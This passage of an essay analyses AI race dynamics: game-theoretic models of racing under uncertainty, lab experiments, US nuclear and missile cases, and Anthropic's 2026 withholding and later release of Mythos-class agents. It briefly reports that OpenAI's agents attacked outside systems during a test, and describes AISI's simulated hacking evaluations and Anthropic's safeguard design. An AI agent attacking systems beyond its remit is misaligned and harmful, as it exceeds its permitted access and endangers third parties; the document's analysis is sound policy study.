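The two risks are equal when the maximum capability is about 1.44, and above that public information is more dangerous. At 1.44, the rivals in the six-month translation would be just under three months apart on average. The article's online version gives a condition that would put the crossover at about 2.84, but that condition doesn't follow from the article's formulas.

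The comparison is between averages over every gap that might have arisen, so it doesn't show that a leader six months ahead should hope nobody finds out. Public knowledge of the gap is harmful when the race is close, but a leader can be fully safe when both sides know it is six months ahead.

### When luck matters

In less decisive races, public information is safer than private information. In the article's main example, which sets enmity at 0.9 and maximum capability at 1.44, this holds when decisiveness is below 6 and reverses above it. States that know they are equally capable cut corners because a tiny advantage would settle the race, and they have much less reason to do so once luck can overturn that advantage. States that don't know each other's capability expect a larger gap, so a little luck changes their choices less. If decisiveness falls to nearly zero, all states choose full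 safety.

Having no information is never riskier than having private information, at any level of decisiveness. The two cases differ in whether states know their own capabilities, so this result doesn't show that ignorance about a rival is safer. Since an AI developer already knows how good its own model is, the relevant comparison for a leader unsure about its rival is between private and public information. Which of those is riskier depends on decisiveness and the likely size of the gap.

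Lower enmity also makes knowing a rival's capability more useful for reducing risk. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk in a fully decisive race is 0.42 if the states know each other's capabilities and 0.56 if they don't. This result is the model's strongest support for the idea that doubt about a rival makes a leader careless, and it applies when the competitors are close and losing is bad but far from ruinous. Much of the market for agents may meet these conditions, since customers who write software change suppliers fairly easily.

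Reducing the loser's losses can lower risk more than either disclosure or secrecy. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner must donate half, and firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms that start with an enmity of 0.9 then behave as if it were about 0.56. The risk with public information falls from 0.63 to 0.46, whereas hiding or revealing capabilities in the same race changes it by only two percentage points. Risk also depends very much on the number of competitors. With five firms instead of two, their formula gives a risk of 0.81.

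The model assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. This fits agents badly, because a developer that comes second will probably still release its agent. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which the loser's safety affects the risk. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, the risk of disaster in a fully decisive race with no information and capabilities from 0 to 1 rises from 0.44 to 0.69. Each state gets less of the benefit from its own caution, so it is less cautious.

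The states also choose their level of safety once, at the start. They can use knowledge of a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but they can't reward the rival for being careful or retaliate if it isn't.

### A rival that may not have stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let competitors respond to each other during the race. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Profits continue after both firms stop, but until then a disaster may end them for both firms for good.

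If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would never advance again. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes further. Competition still takes the technology beyond what a monopolist might choose.

Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped. Stopping first becomes risky, because the rival will pull ahead until it learns of the stop, and a disaster may happen before then.

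Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which disasters arrive at an average rate of one per unit of time. Two firms that stop together immediately each get 10 times current profit, and two that race forever each get 1.18 times. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74 times. Racing forever is self-enforcing only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival. At a delay of 15, the rival has a one in 16 chance of noticing a stop before the disaster, but stopping is still about as good as racing because a safe future is worth so much more than a continued race. If both firms are known to be rational, only extreme ignorance of each other's actions keeps them racing, and even then an agreement to stop together could hold.

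The result is much worse if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. The firms' behavior depends on their *trust*, the probability each assigns to the other being rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and both outcomes are stable. When it is high, a firm is willing to stop first, so two rational firms become less likely to race forever as their trust increases.

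At some levels of trust, speeding up news about the rival can at first make things worse. Suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 9 to 100, or about an 8% chance, and the firms have planned to stop together immediately. Each firm could instead keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting keeps the firm from falling behind, a gain of 1.18 − 0.74, or about 0.44. If the rival has stopped, waiting is a mistake, because the firm alone prolongs the danger until the news arrives.

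With an average delay of 2.5, the loss from that mistake is 5. Weighted by the odds, the loss is 9 × 5 = 45, slightly more than 100 × 0.44 = 44, so the firms follow the plan. With a delay of 1, the loss is only about 3.1 and the weighted loss falls to 9 × 3.1, or about 28, so both firms prefer to wait for proof. As a result, neither stops and no proof ever appears.

Still faster news makes it worthwhile to stop first, because a rational rival will follow quickly:

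| Average delay | Weighted cost of waiting for proof | Weighted gain from stopping first | Weighted loss if the rival never stops | What rational firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 45 | 15 | 44 | Stop together at once, or race for ever |
| 1 | 28 | 32 | 44 | Race for ever |
| 0.5 | 17 | 46 | 44 | Can gain by stopping first |

Stopping together fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3, and stopping first is worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56. If better monitoring shortens the delay to somewhere between those values, neither way of ending the race works.

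Even in the bottom row, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that, at these odds, the probability of two rational firms racing for ever is at most 90%. If each firm thought the other had an even chance of being rational, the same monitoring would put that probability below 1%. Greater trust between the firms would therefore lower this limit far more than another improvement in speed.

In this model, the firms don't know how their rival behaves. They start level and advance equally fast, so neither is uncertain about the size of a lead. A leader could know exactly how far ahead it is and still not know whether the rival would stop if the leader did.

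To apply the model to agents, suppose that advancing means releasing increasingly autonomous agents and stopping means releasing no more. A launch is easy to notice, but a decision not to launch is much harder to see, because a company that has released nothing may be holding its agent back or may not have finished it. A rival's silence causes trouble in the model because it is ambiguous in the same way.

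The model also assumes that a firm that stops can't restart, whereas a company that withholds an agent this month can release it next month. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might support earlier stops as well as longer races. They also assume that the danger comes from development and ends when development stops, whereas agents already working for customers would remain dangerous after their developers stopped. In a variant where the danger persists, firms respond to how fast it is growing, so a high but steady risk doesn't restrain them. Uniformly higher risk even lengthens the race, because a firm that already expects disaster has little to lose by continuing.

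### Internal models and the longest tolerable delay

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a situation closer to that of an AI company with unreleased models. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. No disaster happens while deployed technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger depends on how far the technology is ahead of safety research. *Pacing* means that both firms develop at speed *g*, and *racing* means that both develop at speed 1.

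If the firms' capabilities are *A*₁ and *A*₂, firm 1's profit at any moment is:

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

Here α is how much a firm gains from its own progress and β is how much it loses from its rival's. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate *r* of 3. Suppose also that the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, is a constant λ whenever deployed technology is ahead of safety.

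When the firms can see all of each other's progress, they can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5, because the profit from racing outweighs the danger. Between 0.5 and (1 − *g*)α, which is 1, both pacing and racing are stable, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the article's examples, where the hazard grows with the distance from safety, a leader is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396, or 1.5% less, if it slows down until the rival catches up, so it races. If it expected the rival to start pacing once they were level, slowing down would be the better choice.

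Now suppose each firm keeps every internal model hidden for a fixed time *L* before deploying it, and that the model earns nothing and endangers nobody until then. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival finds out when the firm deploys the first model it developed at the faster pace. The rival then starts racing too, but the models it develops at that pace take another *L* to reach the market. By then, the firm that cheated has a lasting lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

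For these numbers, the value of pacing is 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.4. The value of cheating is:

(1 − *E*) ÷ (1.5 + λ) + *E* ÷ (2 + λ), where *E* = e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*)

The first part is the profit earned while the rival's deployed models still reflect the slow pace, and the rest comes after the rival's response reaches the market. Pacing is sustainable as long as cheating is worth no more than 0.4. With a hazard of 0.7, cheating is worth exactly 0.4 when *E* is 0.648, which gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.197. With a hazard of 0.9, *E* is 0.232 and the longest tolerable lag is 0.609.

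| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

These units can't be converted into months, because one unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability, and nobody has measured that time for an AI company. Readers therefore can't use the table to judge whether two months is too long to keep a model internal. They can instead compare the longest tolerable lag with the average time a disaster takes to arrive once deployed technology is ahead of safety. At a hazard of 0.7, that average is 1.4 units, and the longest tolerable lag is about 14% of it. At a hazard of 0.9, the lag is about 55% of the corresponding average.

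Hidden progress reduces safety in this model only at intermediate levels of danger. The firms race even when they can see everything if the danger is low, and they can keep pacing however long their models stay hidden if it is high enough. Similarly, for the leader deciding alone whether to wait, doubt mattered only when the harm from an accident and the loss from coming second were within a certain range of each other.

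Faster safety research can make up for poor information. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms would give up less growth by pacing, and the lag would matter only at hazards between 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.7, the firms could then sustain pacing at any lag. But pacing would not be guaranteed. When internal models are hidden, both firms racing is always an equilibrium, because a firm that expects the other to race has no reason to pace by itself.

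This model needs the fewest extra assumptions to fit agents, because the danger and the profits come from what the firms deploy. Capability can represent the autonomy of the agents a developer sells. But the firms in the model don't decide what to release. Every internal model reaches the market after the same delay, so a leader can't keep a finished agent in reserve. A real leader with such a reserve could respond as soon as it detected cheating, which would reduce the reward for cheating and presumably lengthen the tolerable lag. The model also treats internal agents as harmless. Developers can't rely on that, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test in the summer of 2026.

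### Drexler's case for living with uncertainty

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks lasting uncertainty should discourage states from racing. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that a state can't be sure what its adversary has built or stolen, what the next generation of AI will do, or whether better AI would win a war. No state can therefore be confident of victory, and each would do better to seek verified limits and better defences than to stake its security on dominance. He adds that ending the uncertainty might be dangerous, because a state that was clearly going to lose might see this as a threat to its existence and resort to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. Drexler's argument works well against a state that races because it expects to dominate, but it is weaker against defensive deployment, because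 a leader who doubts it will win can still be afraid of losing.

### Which kind of ignorance matters

Drexler's uncertainty about who would win is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues call low decisiveness. Both this uncertainty and the doubt in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* about whether anyone can build superintelligence favour caution, because a race tends to be safer when everyone is unsure what effort will achieve.

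Doubt about the rival's capability raises the risk when luck plays a large part or when the competitors are sure to be close, but it can lower the risk when a small advantage decides the race and the gap might be large. This is compatible with Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race model, in which firms that could see each other filed sooner.

Not knowing what the rival is doing is more consistently harmful. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can respond to a rival's restraint with their own, but only if they can see the rival's restraint. Better information usually helps them, except in the middle range where it encourages each to wait for the other. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't respond this way, and that is an important reason why knowledge looks more dangerous there.

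A real leader may be ignorant of all these things at once, and about several rivals. Suppose two competitors are both four months behind. One would stop if the leader did, and the other would use the pause to catch up. Restraint is a much better choice against the first, but even a perfect measurement of the lead would not distinguish them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a case like the second, in which the leading state pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the one behind keeps racing.

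The leader's beliefs about the race also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it doesn't think so itself. They also warn that exaggerated talk of rapid, certain progress could raise the risk. A company that tells investors the next few months will decide the race may give its rivals a reason to hurry, even if they have measured its lead accurately.

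## How people and states acted when they did not know who was ahead

In the formal models, competitors work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people are less consistent. Researchers have watched people compete in small races for money, and governments have competed for much larger stakes without knowing how far along their rivals were.

### A race between two imaginary companies

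In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played online as two companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did.

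Only a player who won or tied faced any danger, in the form of a setback that wiped out everything that player had earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against an opponent who never does, wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it and can expect about 99 units. Players are therefore tempted to be slightly less safe than their opponent.

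Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices isn't significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

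They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the predictions fail. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a choice, an opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4 (a coefficient of 0.863), raising an even chance to 70%. The coefficient was smaller in the two most detailed models (0.640 and 0.607) but still clearly significant.

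The evidence on falling behind is much less clear than the title suggests. In the most detailed model, the effect of being one step further ahead depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Effect of one more step ahead on the log-odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the opponent played Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +0.170 |
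| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 |

Being behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe mainly when they and their opponent had both just played Safe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model omitted the player's first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, players seem to have been more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, neither the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) was significant at the usual 5% level.

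Players could also see their opponent's steps, earnings and accumulated risk throughout the race. The experiment therefore concerns the fear of falling behind a visible rival, and it can't show what people do when they don't know the margin. Copying a rival's last move is closer to reactive than to pre-emptive deployment. The closest thing to pre-emption was choosing Unsafe in the first round, before a player had seen how the opponent behaved. Many players did this, and they tended to choose Unsafe more often in later rounds too.

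Falling behind does not always make people push harder. In the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, where players also knew each other's positions, those who were level made the most effort and those who were behind made the least. The results may differ because catching up in a patent race means spending more on research, whereas the Unsafe move paid extra straight away.

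### Races with hidden rivals

Economists have often assumed that each firm in a patent race can see how far the others have got. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, calls this assumption questionable because firms often do their research in secret. A few experiments hide some information about rivals, but none involves a technology that could harm outsiders.

In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) had 192 students trade in groups of six. The price of an asset rose by 2% every half-second, but at a random moment its true value stopped growing. Each trader learned this at a different time within a known window. The first three to sell got the current price, and the other three got the lower true value. Traders therefore gained by waiting, but only until three others had sold.

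In one version of the experiment, the window during which traders learned the news lasted 50 half-second periods. In another it lasted 90, which left traders less sure whether their rivals already knew. The first seller waited 7.0 periods after learning the news when the window was long and 4.0 when it was short, although the argument for early deployment implies that the extra doubt should have made traders sell sooner. Doubt about when others will sell makes it harder to act just before them, much as secrecy does in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race.

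With the longer window, fewer rivals also learn the news at any given moment, which may explain part of the extra patience. The traders still sold earlier than the theory predicted. It predicted a wait of 23 periods with the long window, but even the third seller waited only 12. The recorded waits are somewhat too short because they leave out traders who had not sold when the round ended.

In a third version of the game, traders with the long window could see each sale as it happened. This made no significant difference to how long the first seller waited. But the next trader sold about four periods after the first, compared with 23 when sales were hidden. A company can't sell an agent to the public in secret, so AI developers are like the traders who could see each sale. If developers behaved similarly, the first launch could quickly set off several more.

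Competition makes people hurry. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) gave 72 students an investment whose value moved up and down at random but tended to rise. In groups of three, the first to invest received its full value minus a private cost, and nobody could see the others' costs or moves until the round was over. The median player invested at a value of about 66 or 67, while players with no rivals waited until it reached about 80 in one version and 87 in another. Players also became hastier with practice. The profit they demanded started at 7 or 8 points and fell by roughly 3 to 5 points over 25 rounds. But the experiment had no version in which players could see each other's costs, so the results don't show how much of the hurry came from ignorance.

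*Experimenting with contests for experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) compared open and hidden results in contests to produce an innovation that might turn out to be impossible. Contests worked better when players knew only their own successes and failures, whether one winner took the prize or several people shared it. The organiser of such a contest wants somebody to succeed, but for a dangerous technology, a rule that keeps more competitors trying could be a disadvantage.

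Simulation games such as the one in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025) can take players through an entire AI race. Organisers could help settle this question by running the same scenario twice, once with each side's progress hidden and once with it visible.

### Four American decisions

The United States has been uncertain about a rival's technology several times. In the following four cases, historians now know roughly what the rival had, so we can compare what American officials believed with what was true.

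| Case | What officials believed | What was true | What they did at first | What they did once they knew more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Germany might be ahead | Germany never got a reactor to work | Built a bomb as fast as they could | Finished the bomb and used it against Japan |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | The Soviet Union was years from an atomic bomb | It tested one in August 1949 | Worked slowly on a hydrogen bomb | Made the hydrogen bomb urgent |
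| Sputnik, 1957 | There was no need to hurry | A Soviet satellite was almost ready | Let their own satellite programme slip | Launched a satellite within four months |
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | The Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles | The United States was ahead | Built missiles quickly | Kept building |

### The German bomb

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about German progress. They quote Einstein as saying that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." They describe this as a letter to Roosevelt, but the quotation comes from *Newsweek* in 1947, when Roosevelt had been dead for two years and Einstein knew that Germany had failed.

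The Americans knew little about the German nuclear programme in either 1939 or 1942, so uncertainty about it doesn't explain when they sped up their own. Between those years they became much more confident that a bomb would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans understood the problem well enough to forecast when they would have a bomb. The United States was also at war by then.

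In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos seized scientific papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany wasn't close to building an atomic bomb. Such news should make a frightened leader more patient. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project when he learned that Germany had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

Some of them worried most that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but he and others remained uneasy until after the first test, on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the Americans took the remaining risk then. They were still fighting Japan and had spent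 about $2 billion on a weapon that was almost finished.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most probable date, so the United States had overestimated its lead by almost four years.

The government then had to decide whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. In October its scientific advisers on atomic weapons, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against doing so. Most of them thought the United States should never build one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the government to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. Both groups argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb, so the United States could safely come second. President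 Harry Truman overruled them and announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

Of the four cases, the hydrogen bomb decision best fits the argument for early deployment. The United States had been in no hurry, but it lost confidence in its lead and abandoned restraint before it knew whether the Soviet Union could build the same weapon. However, that restraint had been partly involuntary, since nobody worked out a practical design until 1951. Truman was also deciding whether to develop a weapon, which is more like an AI company training a new internal model than releasing an agent.

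The fear turned out to be reasonable, because Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before their atomic test. Andrei Sakharov, one of those scientists, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon of a different design in 1953 and one comparable to the American bomb in 1955, so the American lead was about three years. Because the United States came first, nobody found out whether the advisers were right about the consequences of coming second.

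### Sputnik

Before October 1957, the American and Soviet governments each knew that the other was planning a satellite. President Dwight Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave speed a low priority, and the American satellite project, Vanguard, was repeatedly delayed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he made Vanguard urgent. In December, the rocket exploded on the launch pad during the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite.

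But in September 1956 Army engineers under Wernher von Braun had flown another American rocket, which could probably have put a satellite into orbit with a live final stage. The government had chosen Vanguard instead and didn't let the Army try. In November 1957 it gave the Army permission to prepare a launch, and 12 weeks later the first American satellite, Explorer 1, was in orbit.

Restraint ended after a surprise in this case too, but the United States was responding to a capability the Soviet Union had already shown. The United States could catch up quickly because it had technology in reserve that was nearly finished. OpenAI was in a similar position when DeepSeek released R1, which many people compared to Sputnik, because OpenAI had already built o3. The United States still suffered the embarrassment of coming second, which was most of what it lost. Launching its own satellite four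 months earlier would have done little for its security, though the Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik had obvious military uses.

### The missile gap

The rocket that carried Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev wanted to discourage the Americans from competing, but he gave them a reason to build missiles faster.

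According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961 and the Soviet Union had four. In June 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after new satellite photographs, the agencies cut this to between 10 and 25. By the September estimate, the American lead may have been less than two to one instead of ten to one, but in either case the United States had been ahead while believing it was behind.

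American officials who had justified the missile programme by pointing to a Soviet lead didn't cancel it after learning that the Soviet Union was not ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. That date is slightly early for missiles in service, which peaked at 1,054 in 1967, but both figures are far above what the United States needed to match the Soviet force of 1961. Some of the growth may have been sensible preparation for a future Soviet build-up, which did follow.

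Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race, because they didn't know how far it had got. Khrushchev publicised his missiles but prevented anyone from counting them, and this combination of publicity and secrecy frightened the Americans. AI developers that praise their unreleased models may frighten each other in the same way.

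### How far weapons programmes resemble AI releases

Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and the response to Sputnik both followed bad news about the American lead, and better information wouldn't have prevented either. Of these cases, only in the missile gap did the country that was ahead hurry because it wrongly believed it was behind. The Americans began the wartime atomic bomb project without knowing how far Germany had got, but they might have built the bomb quickly even if they had known, since they were at war and expected it to work.

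These are also four of the most famous technology races of the last century. A government that was unsure about its rival and waited would be much harder to find in the historical record, so these cases can't show how often uncertainty leads governments to rush.

A nuclear missile can deter an attack for 30 years without leaving its silo, provided the enemy knows it exists, but an AI agent can't help its developer keep customers until the developer releases it. Countries therefore had much less need to use their weapons than AI companies have to release their agents. The dangers also differ, because an agent on sale works for thousands of people every day, and any of them may give it an instruction that its developer never tested.

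Satellite photographs corrected the American estimate of Soviet missiles within months, but they can't show how capable a rival's internal AI models are. A developer that has overestimated its rival could therefore stay wrong for longer than the US Air Force did.

A missile programme is hard to reverse because it creates bases, contracts and jobs that depend on it. A company can switch off an AI agent in an afternoon, so learning that a rival is behind might have more effect in AI. But an agent is harder to withdraw once customers depend on it, so a developer that released one out of fear may have to keep it running even after learning that its rival was a year behind.

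## Agents withheld and released in 2026

Several times in 2026, leading AI companies withheld their strongest agents, which they could have sold, and kept selling weaker ones. None switched to selling only tools. The companies didn't know what their rivals had internally, so these decisions are a fairly direct test of the claim that a leader unsure of its lead deploys early.

### Claude Mythos Preview

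When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave access only to a selected group of technology companies and security specialists, including Amazon Web Services. The model was very good at finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. Anthropic wanted the group to strengthen its defences with the model before such skills spread, and called the scheme Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a technical report on a model without also selling it.

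In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale but hoped customers would eventually be able to use models of the same class safely. It needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it would try them first on a less dangerous model. Anthropic therefore made a wider release conditional on its own safety work, without mentioning what its competitors might do.

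Withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company had another model to sell. On 16 April it released Claude Opus 4.7, which it conceded fell short of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 still beat the latest models from OpenAI and Google on several important benchmarks in Anthropic's own chart, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A leader loses few customers by withholding its best agent if its second-best is ahead of everything its rivals have released. Most arguments about restraint compare deploying an agent with deploying nothing, but Anthropic could deploy a weaker agent instead.

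### How far ahead Anthropic was

Outsiders disagreed about the size of Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. But *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the writer Ramez Naam placed the model on Epoch's general scale and found it only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. Naam took this to mean that Anthropic had mostly caught up after being some way behind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the comparison is meaningful.

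AISI, the British testing institute, had a more concrete test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking puzzles. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

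So OpenAI had a comparable hacking agent just over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. This is consistent with Epoch's figure of seven months ahead of trend, since OpenAI could be ahead of the trend too. But a leading developer that took the figure as its lead over OpenAI would have made a serious mistake.

Two weeks later the gap seemed to widen again. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had kept improving the model while withholding it from the public.

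Ten attempts are too few to measure a lead, however. The difference between three successes and two means almost nothing. Even six against two is weak evidence, because two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. Success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. Neither result shows how many months ahead Anthropic was, and AISI could test only the models that companies gave it, so OpenAI might have had a stronger one in training.

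### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

Anthropic kept its restriction for almost six weeks after the GPT-5.5 result. On 9 June it began selling a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

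Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to vetted users. If a Fable 5 customer sends certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system hands them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can't complete the dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system also does this with some requests that could help a competitor copy the model. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions never used the weaker model. Fable 5 was an agent, and Penn suggested that customers could leave it working overnight on jobs such as reviewing all of a company's code.

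Better safeguards are the best of the three explanations usually offered for the release. Anthropic had named them as its condition for release two months earlier, before it could know how GPT-5.5 would do in AISI's test. It also released the general agent but withheld the hacking skills that had worried it in April, which fits that condition.

Revenue explains why Anthropic wanted to sell the model, but it can't easily explain the delay. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, and a powerful new product makes a listing more attractive. Penn said Anthropic wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could". But a company interested only in sales would have started selling in April, when no competitor had publicly matched the model.

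The case that rivals' progress prompted the release is weaker. AISI's April result may have hurried the work that led to Fable 5, since it came about six weeks before the launch and a launch takes weeks to prepare. It may also have made withholding seem less useful, because keeping a hacking agent off the market protects fewer people once another company has one. But Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, an unlikely choice for a company trying to keep customers from switching to a rival, although the model may have cost more to run. An internal plan showing whether Anthropic set the June date before or after 30 April would help settle this.

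Not everyone shared Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards. Shortly after the release, the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable. *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the suspension, gave slightly less than even odds that the suspension would end by 1 July. It also argued that the safeguards had an almost impossible task, because an engineer repairing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it ask for much the same help. Blocking every such request would remove much of Fable 5's ability to write software.

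The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, according to SC Magazine UK. This weakens the claim that Anthropic had finished its safety work by 9 June, but it doesn't show that fear of a rival made the company stop too soon. Anthropic may instead have misjudged how good its safeguards were, or the government may have been too cautious.

### What the wait cost

In October, Amodei replied to a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was holding back Mythos-class models from February, when Anthropic first had them, until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

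Amodei wrote this four months after the release, while defending his company's record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. His account is still useful evidence about the argument for early deployment. He believed Anthropic had a lead of some months, knew that waiting would use it up, and waited about fifteen weeks. In terms of the worked example, he seems to have thought the expected harm from an early release was larger than the expected loss from rivals catching up.

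The defenders' head start over Chinese models lasted much longer than their head start over OpenAI. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic later said nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about five and a half months after Anthropic's staff got access. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the lead in this one skill was within the four-to-seven-month range AISI had estimated in July.

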